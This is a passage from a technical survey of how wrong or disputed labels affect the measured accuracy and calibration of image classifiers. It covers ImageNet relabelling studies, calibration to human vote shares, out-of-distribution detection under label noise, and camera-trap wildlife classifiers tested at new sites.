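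Calibrating to the workers' answers improved ECE against those answers but worsened it against the reference labels, while calibrating to the corrected labels did the reverse. A team with only the uncorrected answers would have chosen the wrong version and reported an ECE of 0.45%, when the ECE against the reference labels was almost ten times as large. The estimate in the last column uses the same answers but gives the same ranking as ECE against the reference labels, with calibration to the corrected labels best, then no calibration, then calibration to the workers' answers.

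CLIP was already close to calibrated on this easy task, so recalibrating it could help only slightly but could do much more harm. If workers label 5% of clear animal images as vehicles, fitting to their labels lowers a correct probability of 0.99 to about 0.94.

The results are encouraging for real labelling errors, but the test was probably easier than a medical one would be. Someone who labels a truck as an animal has most likely misclicked or not looked, and such mistakes depend little on the picture. Hanada and Futami did not verify their assumptions on these images, and the original labels they used as a reference can also be wrong. In their separate tests on tabular data with simulated errors, the corrected methods usually lowered ECE, but corrected temperature scaling raised it from 10.7% to 12.1% on one of the four datasets.

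In medicine, the hardest condition to meet is that labellers make their errors independently. If three radiologists overlook the same faint shadow, their agreement makes them look accurate, and adding a fourth with similar training may not help. The method also assumes that each image has one true answer, which the labels measure imperfectly. Where specialists could reasonably defend different diagnoses from the same scan, their disagreement doesn't measure how often they are wrong, and correcting for it would make the classifier more confident than the image justifies.

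## ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images whose labels are wrong or disputed

The photograph collections that researchers use to compare classifiers contain wrong labels too. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) studied ten widely used datasets, including six image datasets, and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the test labels are wrong.

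### How to find suspect labels without checking every image

Northcutt and colleagues used a trained network to pick out suspect labels and paid people to check them.

1. Calculate a network's probabilities for each test image, using a network that did not train on that image.
2. Compare the probabilities with the recorded labels to estimate how often people label each class as each other class. This gives an expected number of wrong labels.
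3. For each image, subtract the highest probability of any other class from the probability of the recorded class. Flag the images with the lowest results, up to the expected number.
4. Show each flagged image to five workers, who choose the recorded label, the network's suggestion, both or neither. Count the label as wrong unless at least three choose the recorded label alone.

On ImageNet, this method flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 validation images, which researchers use for testing because the official test labels are not public. The workers rejected 2,916 of these labels, or 5.8% of the whole set. On CIFAR-10, they rejected 54 of 275 flagged labels, or 0.54% of the test set.

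These figures are minimums, because the workers saw only flagged images. In a separate review, experts spent about a minute on each image and found problems with 41% of the flagged ImageNet labels and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of the images were unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues estimate that the true rate for ImageNet is closer to 20%. By a rough calculation from the experts' figures, about half of these problem images show both the recorded class and the network's suggestion, so their labels are incomplete but do name something in the image.

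### When corrected labels reverse a ranking

Northcutt and colleagues rescored 34 ImageNet classifiers after correcting the wrong labels and removing images without a clear answer, and the ranking hardly changed. But on the 1,428 images that received a new label, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet-large, which matched the wrong labels best, came 29th on the corrected ones, and the small ResNet-18 went from last to first.

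Whether this matters depends on how common such images are. If they make up a share $N$ of the test set, a classifier's corrected accuracy is

$$A = N A_{\text{corrected}} + (1-N) A_{\text{other}}$$

where the two terms on the right use its accuracy on the relabelled images and on the rest. In ImageNet, $N$ is 2.9%. By removing other images at random, the researchers raised $N$ and found that ResNet-18 overtakes the larger ResNet-50 at about 9%. At that point ResNet-18's lead on the relabelled images must be about ten times ResNet-50's lead on the others, since 0.91/0.09 is about 10.

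Large networks may learn people's systematic labelling mistakes from the training set and repeat them, but the study does not establish the cause. The way the images were selected may also exaggerate the effect. The suspect images and suggested new labels came from a ResNet-50, and this probably favours similar networks, such as ResNet-18.

### Why a right answer can count as an error

Many of ImageNet's problems come from how its makers collected the labels. They searched the web for pictures of a class and asked workers only whether that class was present, without showing them alternatives, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024), a blog post presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. One picture labelled "computer mouse" also shows objects from at least 11 other ImageNet classes, including a keyboard, a monitor,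 a printer and a desk, but a classifier gets no credit for naming any of them.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, let people judge several labels side by side. They used six classifiers to propose labels and kept the original label where all six agreed with it. For the other 24,889 images, five people judged each proposed label, and a statistical model combined their answers. About 29% of the relabelled images had several valid labels, either because they show several objects or because ImageNet has two names for the same thing, such as "laptop" and "notebook".

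Their scoring rule counts an answer as right if it matches any valid label. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 82.9%, but Noisy Student, one of the best classifiers at the time, improved only from 88.4% to 90.6%. The original labels scored 90.0% under the same rule, so the best classifiers agreed with the new labels slightly more often than the original labels did.

Some of the progress on the original labels came from learning how ImageNet's makers chose them. Pictures labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so more than one label can be valid. A program that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the recorded one 30% of the time, but Noisy Student matched it 71% of the time. Beyer and colleagues conclude that it had learned patterns in how the labels were chosen. Confidence based on such patterns may be accurate on ImageNet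 but misleading on pictures that other people labelled.

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed every apparent mistake that one large classifier made on a part of ImageNet that already had several labels per image. A panel of five discussed 676 answers and decided that 298 were right, unclear or marked wrong because of a bad label. Their decisions raised the classifier's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. In the title's example, the classifier answered "bagel" for an unbaked bagel labelled "dough". The panel judged about 40% of the remaining 378 mistakes to be obvious to anyone who knows the classes.

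Reviewing only the images on which a classifier disagrees with the label can raise its measured accuracy but hardly ever lower it. If the classifier repeats a wrong label, the answer counts as right and nobody checks it. Relabelling every image avoids this bias.

### The 2026 relabelling of ImageNet

Kisel and colleagues compared earlier studies that corrected ImageNet's labels and found that only 33% of the validation images had the same label in every study that had checked them. The classes themselves cause part of the problem. The class "tiger cat" contains striped domestic cats, South American wild cats and actual tigers, and the validation images for "canoe" show only kayaks.

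Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, trained seven annotators to relabel ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and revise the class definitions. They found more than one valid class in 33.3% of the images, compared with 11% to 22% in earlier studies, partly because they first asked the annotators to label every visible object. About 12% of the original labels are wrong by the new standard. In 4,150 of these cases the image shows a different ImageNet class from the one recorded, and in 1,886 it shows no ImageNet class. The team is still verifying the labels but expects only minor changes.

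The table gives accuracy in per cent. Its last two columns cover images with a single valid class. GPT-5.4 is a chat model from OpenAI, SigLIP2-g was trained on images with text, and the other two models were trained on labelled images.

| Classifier | Original labels | New labels | Original label right | Original label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5 | 77.6 | 80.9 | 46.1 |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.7 | 89.0 | 94.2 | 42.6 |
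| EffNetV2 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 93.8 | 36.7 |
| EVA-02 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 96.9 | 35.6 |

EVA-02 has the highest score on the original labels and the lowest on images whose original label is wrong. This matches the pattern that Northcutt and colleagues found, but these images were not selected using a ResNet-50. On the full benchmark, the new labels move SigLIP2-g from 0.3 points behind EffNetV2 to 0.8 points ahead. Some of that gain could come from the annotation tool, which showed annotators suggestions from OpenCLIP, a model trained, like SigLIP2-g, on images paired with text.

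Test sets derived from ImageNet also contain wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues took the pictures on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g gave the same answer and counted how often the label differed from that answer. It differed for 14.8% of these pictures in ImageNet-A and 2.6% in a set of relabelled ImageNet pictures of the same classes. From this difference, they estimate that at least 433 of ImageNet-A's 7,500 labels are wrong. The estimate assumes that the two models make the same mistake equally often on both sets, which is doubtful because ImageNet-A's pictures were chosen for their difficulty. Still, some of the calibration error that Minderer and colleagues measured on ImageNet-A probably comes from wrong labels.

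### How relabelling changes measured calibration

These relabelling studies measured accuracy but not calibration. New labels don't change a classifier's confidence, though, so any rise in measured accuracy lowers average confidence minus accuracy by the same amount. If SigLIP2-g had an average confidence of 0.89, it would look calibrated overall on the new labels and 2 percentage points overconfident on the old ones. That 2-point gap is about as large as the ECE of the best classifiers that Minderer and colleagues tested on ImageNet.

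Accepting any valid label can make a calibrated classifier appear underconfident. Suppose a classifier assigns 0.5 each to "keyboard" and "monitor" on images that show both. It is calibrated if the dataset labels half of those images "keyboard" and the other half "monitor". If either label counts as correct, all its answers are right, so it is underconfident by 50 percentage points. Lowering the temperature would raise its confidence in "keyboard" only by taking probability away from "monitor", which is just as valid.

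Softmax probabilities add up to 1, so two classes can't both have high probabilities. Beyer and colleagues also trained networks that estimate each class's probability separately, so that "keyboard" and "monitor" can both have a probability of 0.95. Together with a cleaned training set and longer training, this raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.0% to 78.5% on the original labels and from 82.5% to 84.1% on the new ones. For cluttered scenes, the probability that a particular object is in the picture is also more useful to the user, though someone would still have to check how well calibrated these probabilities are.

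### Mistaken labels and real disagreement

A label is mistaken if better information would lead people to replace it. For example, Vasudevan and colleagues found a picture of a bee-fly, a kind of fly, labelled "bee", which anyone who knows insects could correct. But more information would not settle when dough becomes a bagel, because people who agree on everything in the picture can still draw the line between the classes in different places.

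In other cases there is a right answer, but the picture barely shows it. ImageNet labels one snake a Saharan horned viper, which only an expert can easily tell from an American sidewinder. Volkov and colleagues traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label to "sidewinder". Asking 50 more non-experts would not have helped, since they might well have agreed on the wrong species.

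An error rate therefore depends on what counts as an error. Gala's lecture slides, *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision*, cite a dermatologist's check of 504 labelled skin photographs. The dermatologist called 3.4% of the labels wrong and found another 25.5% consistent with the photograph but not clearly established by it. Counting these as errors too would raise the rate to 28.9%.

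### Calibration to one label or to the spread of human answers

CIFAR-10H contains an average of 51 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so disagreement about an image can be measured directly from the share of people who chose each class. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, a preprint from July 2026, Wisdom Dogah uses these shares as the target for calibration. This version of the Brier score, written $BS_{\text{soft}}$, compares each predicted probability with the share of people who chose that class, instead of with 1 or 0.

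Dogah fits one temperature, $T_{\text{hard}}$, to ordinary single labels and another, $T_{\text{soft}}$, to the vote shares on half of the CIFAR-10H images. He compares them on the other half:

$$\text{Gap} = BS_{\text{soft}}(T_{\text{hard}}) - BS_{\text{soft}}(T_{\text{soft}})$$

A positive gap means calibrating to single labels leaves the probabilities further from the human answers than they need to be. For three networks of different sizes, the gap was 0.002 to 0.003, at most about 3% of the Brier score. $T_{\text{soft}}$ was 26% to 32% higher than $T_{\text{hard}}$, so matching people's answers required somewhat lower confidence.

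This is a small study by a single author, and a gap of 0.002 is small enough that details of the method could affect it. Dogah fitted $T_{\text{soft}}$ by minimising the Brier score, which was also the measure used in the comparison, but fitted $T_{\text{hard}}$ by minimising the negative log-likelihood. This gave $T_{\text{soft}}$ an advantage unrelated to disagreement. That advantage probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because isotonic regression, which normally minimises squared error for either kind of label, gave gaps of the same size. The claim that larger networks have larger gaps is based on a change in the third decimal place. On a language task with much more disagreement, the gaps were 0.045 to 0.134.

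A small gap also doesn't show that a classifier handles disputed images well, because each of the two temperatures being compared is applied to every image. For example, a classifier might give ten two-class images the same answer, each with a confidence of 0.95. Everyone agrees with the answer on nine of them, and 60% agree on the tenth. The average agreement is 0.96, so the best temperature for the vote shares raises every confidence to 0.96. That is 36 percentage points too high for the disputed image, and any single temperature that lowered it would also lower the confidence on the other nine.

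### Which target confidence should match

Suppose 60% of annotators call a blurred photograph a cat and 40% call it a dog, while a classifier predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.95. The table shows the Brier score for this photograph under four targets. The last column shows whether a confidence of 0.95 is well calibrated across 100 photographs with the same split of votes, assuming the majority label is correct for 80 of them.

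| Target | Brier score for this photograph | Verdict over 100 such photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded label, by majority vote | 0.005 | Underconfident by 5 points (100 match) |
| Recorded label, from one random annotator | 0.005 if "cat", 1.805 if "dog" | Overconfident by 35 points (about 60 match) |
| True class | 0.005 if a cat, 1.805 if a dog | Overconfident by 15 points (80 match) |
| Spread of answers | 0.245 | Overconfident by 35 points (target 0.60) |

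A majority vote hides the disagreement and rewards the classifier for being more certain. Labels from single random annotators preserve the disagreement across many images. Against such labels, a confidence of 0.95 scores 0.725 on average and a confidence of 0.60 scores 0.480, where lower is better. The difference of 0.245 is the same as when both are scored against the full spread of annotators' labels. A hospital or laboratory with enough images can therefore fit a temperature to the spread using one randomly chosen annotator per image instead of 50.

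The recorded label is the right target only for predicting a score on that dataset. A user who wants to know how many accepted answers are wrong needs the true class, established where possible by evidence such as a biopsy or a museum specimen. Human votes are a poor substitute when classifiers are more accurate than the voters. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the best person tested in an earlier study got 95.4% of the animals and plants right, while the two classifiers that Vasudevan and colleagues examined got 97.4% and 98.4%. If the photographs in the table showed two similar species and the classifier was right on 95 of the 100, its confidence of 0.95 would be correct, and lowering it to 0.60 would discard useful information.

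The spread of expert opinion is the better target when no further test can decide between the classes, or when the user wants to know whether a second expert would agree. Gala similarly argues that an ambiguous picture should get high uncertainty even if the classifier's answer is right. The opinions must come from careful people who know the subject, since hurried workers also disagree about clear pictures. Even then, the spread is imprecise for any one image. With 51 votes, a share of 60% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

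## Images of classes the model was never taught

Correcting a label helps only if the right class is on the classifier's list. If a classifier trained only on cars and trucks receives a photograph of a dog, both of its possible answers are wrong. Softmax still divides a total probability of 1 between them, because it cannot assign any of it to "neither". An unfamiliar breed of dog is an easier case for a cat-or-dog classifier, because "dog" is one of its classes.

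A classifier can also be highly confident in its wrong answer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that training on cars and trucks does not require a network to learn what distinguishes a dog from either. If the dog happens to share some of the features that separate trucks from cars, the network may confidently label it a truck.

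Suppose a classifier gives each of 1,000 images a confidence of 90%, and 90% of its answers are right when every image belongs to a known class. If 200 of the images instead come from unseen classes and receive the same confidence, the classifier gets 720 of the 800 known images right and none of the other 200. Its accuracy falls to 72% while its confidence stays at 90%. In general, if a share $u$ of the images comes from unseen classes, an accuracy of $A$ on known classes becomes $(1-u)A$ overall.

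A calibration set that contains only known classes cannot reveal this gap. Knowing the share of images from unseen classes would not make it possible to fix the gap with a single adjustment. Lowering every confidence to 0.72 would match the overall accuracy, but the classifier would then be underconfident by 18 percentage points on known classes and still overconfident by 72 points on unseen ones. The unseen-class images also reduce F1, because the classifier's 200 answers on them are false positives that lower the known classes' precision.

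Adding a class called "other" helps only if its training images resemble the unfamiliar images the classifier is later given. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It classified bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### Flagging images with low confidence

Out-of-distribution detection gives each image a score and flags the image if its score is below a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed this score as a baseline. This score works to the extent that networks are less confident on unseen classes than on known ones.

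The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of known images that pass a threshold against the share of unseen-class images that pass it, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen known image scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen-class image. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. For example, if three known images score 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60 and two unseen-class images score 0.80 and 0.50, the known image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

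AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can rank images well while its confidence is badly wrong. If every image from a known class scored 0.99 and every image from an unseen class scored 0.95, the AUROC would be 1, although every answer with 95% confidence would be wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel found a milder case with a classifier of handwritten digits. Its confidence separated the digits from black-and-white photographs of animals and vehicles with an AUROC of 0.95, yet it averaged 0.87 on the photographs.

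Even when AUROC is high, most flagged images can belong to known classes if unseen classes are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show unseen classes, and the threshold passes 95% of known-class images and 20% of unseen-class ones. The detector then flags 80 unseen-class images and 495 known-class ones, so only 14% of the flagged images show an unseen class. AUROC does not reflect how common each group is, so Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported precision and recall.

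### Scores from raw scores and features

Some detectors use the raw scores before softmax, because confidence doesn't reflect their overall size. They can use the largest raw score or the energy that Kim and Kwon used to set temperatures.

Other detectors use the network's features, the list of numbers that its second-to-last layer computes for each image. The k-nearest-neighbour method measures the distance from a new image's features to those of the $k$-th closest training image. The Mahalanobis method compares the new image with the average features of each class:

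$$s(x) = -\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

Here $h$ is the new image's feature vector, $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how features vary within classes. Multiplying by the inverse of $\Sigma$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where training images vary little.

A feature-based detector can still fail if the network never learned the features that distinguish a new class from the ones it was taught. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis method to detect dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network gave dogs much the same features as cats.

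### Detectors on classifiers with wrong training labels

Until 2024, researchers nearly always tested these detectors on classifiers trained with carefully labelled images. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) tested 20 detectors on classifiers trained with unreliable labels. All 20 work on a finished classifier without retraining it.

The classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 with either its 100 classes or 20 broader groups, or on Clothing1M, which contains product photographs in 14 classes. Each dataset has a clean set of labels and at least one set with real errors. Paid workers made the errors in the CIFAR labels, and a program assigned the Clothing1M labels from text on shopping websites. The share of wrong labels ranged from 9% to 40%.

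For each real set of wrong labels, the researchers made two artificial sets with the same error rate. In one, every class was equally likely to replace the right one. In the other, each class was mistaken for each other class as often as in the real labels, but the mislabelled images were chosen at random. Together with the clean labels, this gave 22 training sets. The researchers trained three small network architectures on each set, with three random starts and two stopping points per architecture, which gave 396 classifiers.

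The unseen classes came from seven other image collections, which included digits, textures, food and satellite images. The table gives the median AUROC over these collections for five of the detectors, with clean labels and with real label errors. GRAM, the last detector in the table, checks whether correlations between features at several depths of the network fall within the normal range for the predicted class.

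| Detector | CIFAR-10: clean | 9% wrong | 40% wrong | CIFAR-100 (100 classes): clean | 40% wrong | Clothing1M: clean | 38% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Energy | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
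| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Wrong labels made nearly every detector worse on the CIFAR images, even when only 9% of the labels were wrong. On Clothing1M, the feature-based methods held up much better than confidence and energy. These figures are optimistic because each is the best result from 18 classifiers. For example, GRAM did well only with a ResNet-18 and was often worse than guessing with the other two architectures.

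Real labelling errors usually did less harm than the same number of evenly spread artificial ones, though the classifiers were about equally accurate. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that real errors concentrate on certain classes and kinds of image, so a network can learn to be less confident there and stay confident elsewhere. Evenly spread errors lower its confidence on all known images, bringing it closer to its confidence on unseen ones.

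Calibrating the classifier with temperature scaling, fitted on correctly labelled images, made detecting unfamiliar classes by confidence slightly worse. With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change which of two images has the higher confidence, so it can change the AUROC.

### Misclassified images and unseen classes get similar scores

Confidence separated images of unseen classes from known images the classifier got right, but not from known images it got wrong. Its median AUROC for the second comparison was about 0.5, no better than guessing. Only four of the 20 detectors reached a median of 0.6 on that comparison: GRAM, Mahalanobis, a version of Mahalanobis that uses several layers, and ViM, which combines features with raw scores. None of the others exceeded 0.55.

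This helps explain why more accurate classifiers seem to detect unseen classes better. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy on known images, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 for separating images of unseen classes from correctly classified images, and 0.5 for separating them from misclassified ones. If the classifier is 95% accurate, the detector's overall AUROC is 0.93. If wrong training labels reduce accuracy to 60%, the overall AUROC drops to 0.77, even though the AUROC for each group is unchanged. In the experiments, the AUROC for misclassified images had little or no correlation with accuracy, so a more accurate classifier does not fix the detector's weakness on those images.

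Whether it matters depends on what the reviewer does with a flagged image. In the earlier example with 72% accuracy, the 280 errors consist of 80 misclassified known images and 200 images of unseen classes. A score that is low for both groups is useful to someone who only wants to find wrong answers. But a misclassified image needs another label from the list, while an image of an unseen class may need a specialist or a new class. A program that removed every low-confidence image as "not on the list" would discard known images that were just difficult to classify.

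A detector that separated the groups perfectly would pass the 80 misclassified images as familiar, so a person who reviewed only flagged images would never see them. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore question whether detectors should ignore misclassified images. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) found that simple scores based on probabilities were best at finding misclassified images, while the best detector of unfamiliar images depended on the network and on how unfamiliar the images were. It therefore makes sense to use confidence to look for errors and a separate, feature-based score to look for unseen classes.

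Clutter also makes it harder to tell familiar classes from unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues compared ImageNet photographs that Beyer's annotators had given several valid labels with photographs of classes outside ImageNet. Scores based on the classifier's uncertainty separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The classifier can therefore be as uncertain about a desk with a keyboard and a monitor as about an object it has never seen.

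### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The networks in the 2024 experiments were small, and most were trained from scratch. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also tested networks pretrained on ImageNet, using images of bird species and aircraft models with half the classes left out. Detection of the unseen classes was again worse with artificial label errors of 10% and 20%, and when those classes more closely resembled the known ones.

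Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025), in *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, trained a deeper network from scratch with a method that corrects for label errors and cleans up the features. They set each threshold so that 95% of known images passed, then counted how many unseen-class images also passed. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, 28% of unseen-class images passed under the new method and 32% under ordinary k-nearest neighbours. With clean labels, the shares were 14% and 21%. The new method did better in both cases, but wrong labels harmed it at least as much as they harmed nearest neighbours. Two of the rival methods did no better than guessing even with clean labels, which raises doubts about how well the comparison was set up.

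Foundation models may limit the damage from label errors, because some of them learn features without labels. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared several such models without further training and found that k-nearest neighbours worked best with features from DINOv2. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet made detection worse on three of four test sets. With untuned features, k-nearest neighbours doesn't use the user's labels, so swapping labels among known classes cannot affect it, but fine-tuning on those labels would expose it to their errors.

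Unseen classes closely related to the training classes remain hard to detect even with better features. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ImageNet features from those of unseen classes, giving it examples of both, which a real detector would not have. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, its AUROC was below 95%. They call this shortfall irreducible, though a more flexible classifier might reduce it.

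ImageNet's own labelling mistakes provide a harder test. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) re-examined 2,597 validation images that a recent relabelling had left without an ImageNet class. They confirmed that 655 show something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a small fish) labelled "electric ray". Another 962 did contain an ImageNet class. The annotators could not settle the remaining 980, so deciding that an image belongs to no listed class is evidently hard for people too.

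The table shows how many of the 655 images each model accepted as known when the threshold was set to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet images. For each of the first four rows, the researchers chose the detector that did best on this test.

| Model | Unseen-class images accepted |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.2% |
| DINOv2 | 68.7% |
| DINOv3, its successor | 64.4% |
| SigLIP2-g, ImageNet class names only | 71.8% |
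| SigLIP2-g, with names of similar classes from a chat model | 51.3% |
| SigLIP2-g, with the correct names of the unseen classes | 6.0% |

EVA-02, the most accurate classifier in the study, accepted 65.0% of these images, compared with 16.9% of those in NINCO, an earlier test set that people had also checked. Its best AUROC on the new images was 0.84, so a classifier can have a fairly high AUROC and still accept many images of classes it was never taught.

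SigLIP2-g did much better with extra names because probability could go to them instead of to the ImageNet classes. A chat model suggested 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class, and the detector flagged images whose similarity fell mostly on these extra names. When given the correct names of the untaught classes, it missed only 6% of their images, so its features do distinguish most of these objects. The difficulty is guessing beforehand which classes will appear.

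Errors in the training labels may partly explain these results, though Rozumnyi and colleagues did not vary them. ImageNet's makers collected the training and validation images in the same way, so the training set probably contains similar mistakes. If it includes other Denison barbs labelled "electric ray", a detector that looks for the nearest training image will find a close match and accept the fish as known.

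## Wildlife images from new sites

A camera trap takes pictures when it senses heat or movement. Ecologists fix dozens or hundreds of them to trees and posts to find out which animals live in an area. Nobody aims the camera or waits for a good view, so the pictures combine most of the difficulties covered so far. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) list six difficulties: poor light, motion blur, animals that are small in the frame, animals behind bushes or rocks, camouflage, and animals so close that only part of the body is visible.

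Wind and rising heat also trigger the cameras, and animals often leave before a burst of pictures ends. The resulting empty frames belong to an unseen class if the classifier's labels include only species. Labels can also be wrong, because people often label a whole burst at once even though the animal may appear in only a few of its pictures.

All the pictures from one camera also have the same background. If most training pictures with a certain fallen log show coyotes, a network can learn to label a picture "coyote" whenever the log appears. This works on other pictures from the same camera, and the network's confidence may look well calibrated there, but it doesn't work on pictures from a camera elsewhere. Beery and colleagues give the example of a commercial image-labelling service that labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but did not include "cow" in its top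 five labels for two pictures of cows on a beach.

### How much accuracy fell at new locations

Beery and colleagues measured this loss with 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet, to recognise 15 classes of animal in pictures taken on even-numbered days at ten of the cameras. They tested it on pictures from odd-numbered days at the same ten cameras and on pictures from nine cameras not used in training. The error rates in the table exclude empty frames.

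| Method | Whole picture, known cameras | Whole picture, new cameras | Cropped to the animal, known cameras | Cropped to the animal, new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each picture alone | 19.1% | 41.0% | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Most confident answer in each burst | 17.7% | 34.5% | 7.1% | 15.8% |

The error rate roughly doubled at the new cameras under every method. The overall mix of species was similar at the known and new cameras, so a change in species probably does not explain the increase. These error rates are now mainly of historical interest, but keeping whole locations out of training is still the right way to test a wildlife classifier. The wildlife task in the study of 420 classifiers by Roschewitz and colleagues also used new camera locations.

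### Why cropping to the animal helps

Cropping removes most of the background, so the network can rely on it less. It also makes the animal larger in the network's input. The network that Beery and colleagues used takes images 299 pixels wide as input. If a photograph is 2,000 pixels wide and a fox takes up 200 of them, shrinking the whole photograph to fit leaves the fox 30 pixels wide, while cropping first keeps all 200.

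In their experiment, cropping reduced the gap in error between known and new cameras from 22 percentage points to 11. But error at new cameras was 2.4 times as high as at known ones, up from 2.2 times with whole pictures. Crops still contain some background, and lighting, camera type and viewing angle also vary between sites.

People drew the boxes around the animals in this experiment. In practice, a detection program such as MegaDetector, which finds animals without naming their species, has to draw the boxes. If it misses an animal, the classifier never receives that animal's image. If it mistakes a bush for an animal, the classifier has to assign the bush a species.

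### A British classifier on pictures from other projects

Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, tested this kind of two-stage system on British wildlife. He fine-tuned DeepFaune, an open classifier for European animals, on 42,719 crops in 28 British classes and paired the result with MegaDetector to make DeepFaune-UK. Version 1.2 uses an older DeepFaune network built on DINOv2, and version 1.3 uses a newer one built on DINOv3.

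The outside test pictures came from MammalWeb, a British citizen-science project. Fergus reviewed all 21,640 by hand, correcting species labels and the boxes around animals. He then found that 1,039 were exact copies of pictures in his own archive, 954 of them in the training set. He removed every sequence (a burst of pictures from one visit) that contained a copy, which left 20,212 pictures in 5,579 sequences.

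Even if version 1.2 had classified every copy correctly, the copies would have raised its accuracy on the full set by only about half a percentage point. A more serious concern is that the same contributors' other pictures may come from cameras that also supplied training pictures. Fergus therefore repeated the test on 1,850 pictures from 26 contributors for whom he had found no copies in the archive. This subset may still not be fully independent, because his check could not find resized or re-saved copies.

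He scored each classifier in two ways. Strict accuracy requires the exact species. Like-for-like accuracy accepts the coarser names DeepFaune uses, such as "squirrel" for a red or grey squirrel. On both measures, an empty frame counts as correct if the system reports no animal. SpeciesNet, in the last row, is Google's classifier for wildlife worldwide.

| Classifier | Strict accuracy | Like-for-like accuracy | Like-for-like, contributors with no copies |
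|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-UK 1.2 | 88.8% | 88.8% | 90.5% |
| DeepFaune-UK 1.3 | 90.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepFaune 1.5.0 | 56.5% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| SpeciesNet | 59.0% | 73.4% | 79.1% |

The British versions' large lead in strict accuracy comes mostly from the labels they use. DeepFaune has no separate labels for red and grey squirrels, and it labels birds only by group. SpeciesNet has labels for these species but often gives a broader one when its confidence is low, such as "rabbit and hare family" for 2,609 pictures. As a result, it had the highest precision and the lowest recall of the four.

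DeepFaune's like-for-like lead of 2.6 points over version 1.2 is less certain than one might expect from 20,212 pictures, because pictures in a sequence are nearly identical and sequences from one contributor often share a camera. When Fergus resampled whole sequences, the 95% interval for the lead was 1.8 to 3.3 points. When he resampled contributors, it was −0.2 to 4.6, so the lead might not hold at other sites.

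Frames labelled empty caused more than a third of version 1.2's errors. It predicted an animal in 848 of these 2,857 frames, most often a cat. Version 1.3 predicted an animal in the same 848, because the mistakes begin with the detector and the classifier has no "empty" class. Some of the 848 were mislabelled. Fergus checked a random 48 and found an animal in at least five.

A larger vocabulary also lets the classifier make more kinds of mistakes. Version 1.2 labelled 407 roe deer as fallow deer, which do not occur in the MammalWeb test set. Version 1.3 made this mistake 126 times.

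Training on more pictures from the same sites did not improve accuracy. When Fergus retrained version 1.2's classifier on a tenth of the crops, its average like-for-like accuracy was 88.7%, compared with 87.9% when he retrained it on all of them. He suggests that further labelling should cover new sites and easily confused species, though he did not test this.

### Why the validation and outside scores are not directly comparable

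Version 1.2 had a macro-F1 of 0.958 on validation pictures, which came from the same archive as the training set, and a like-for-like macro-F1 of 0.850 on the MammalWeb pictures. The two figures cover different classes and use different scoring rules, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to new sites.

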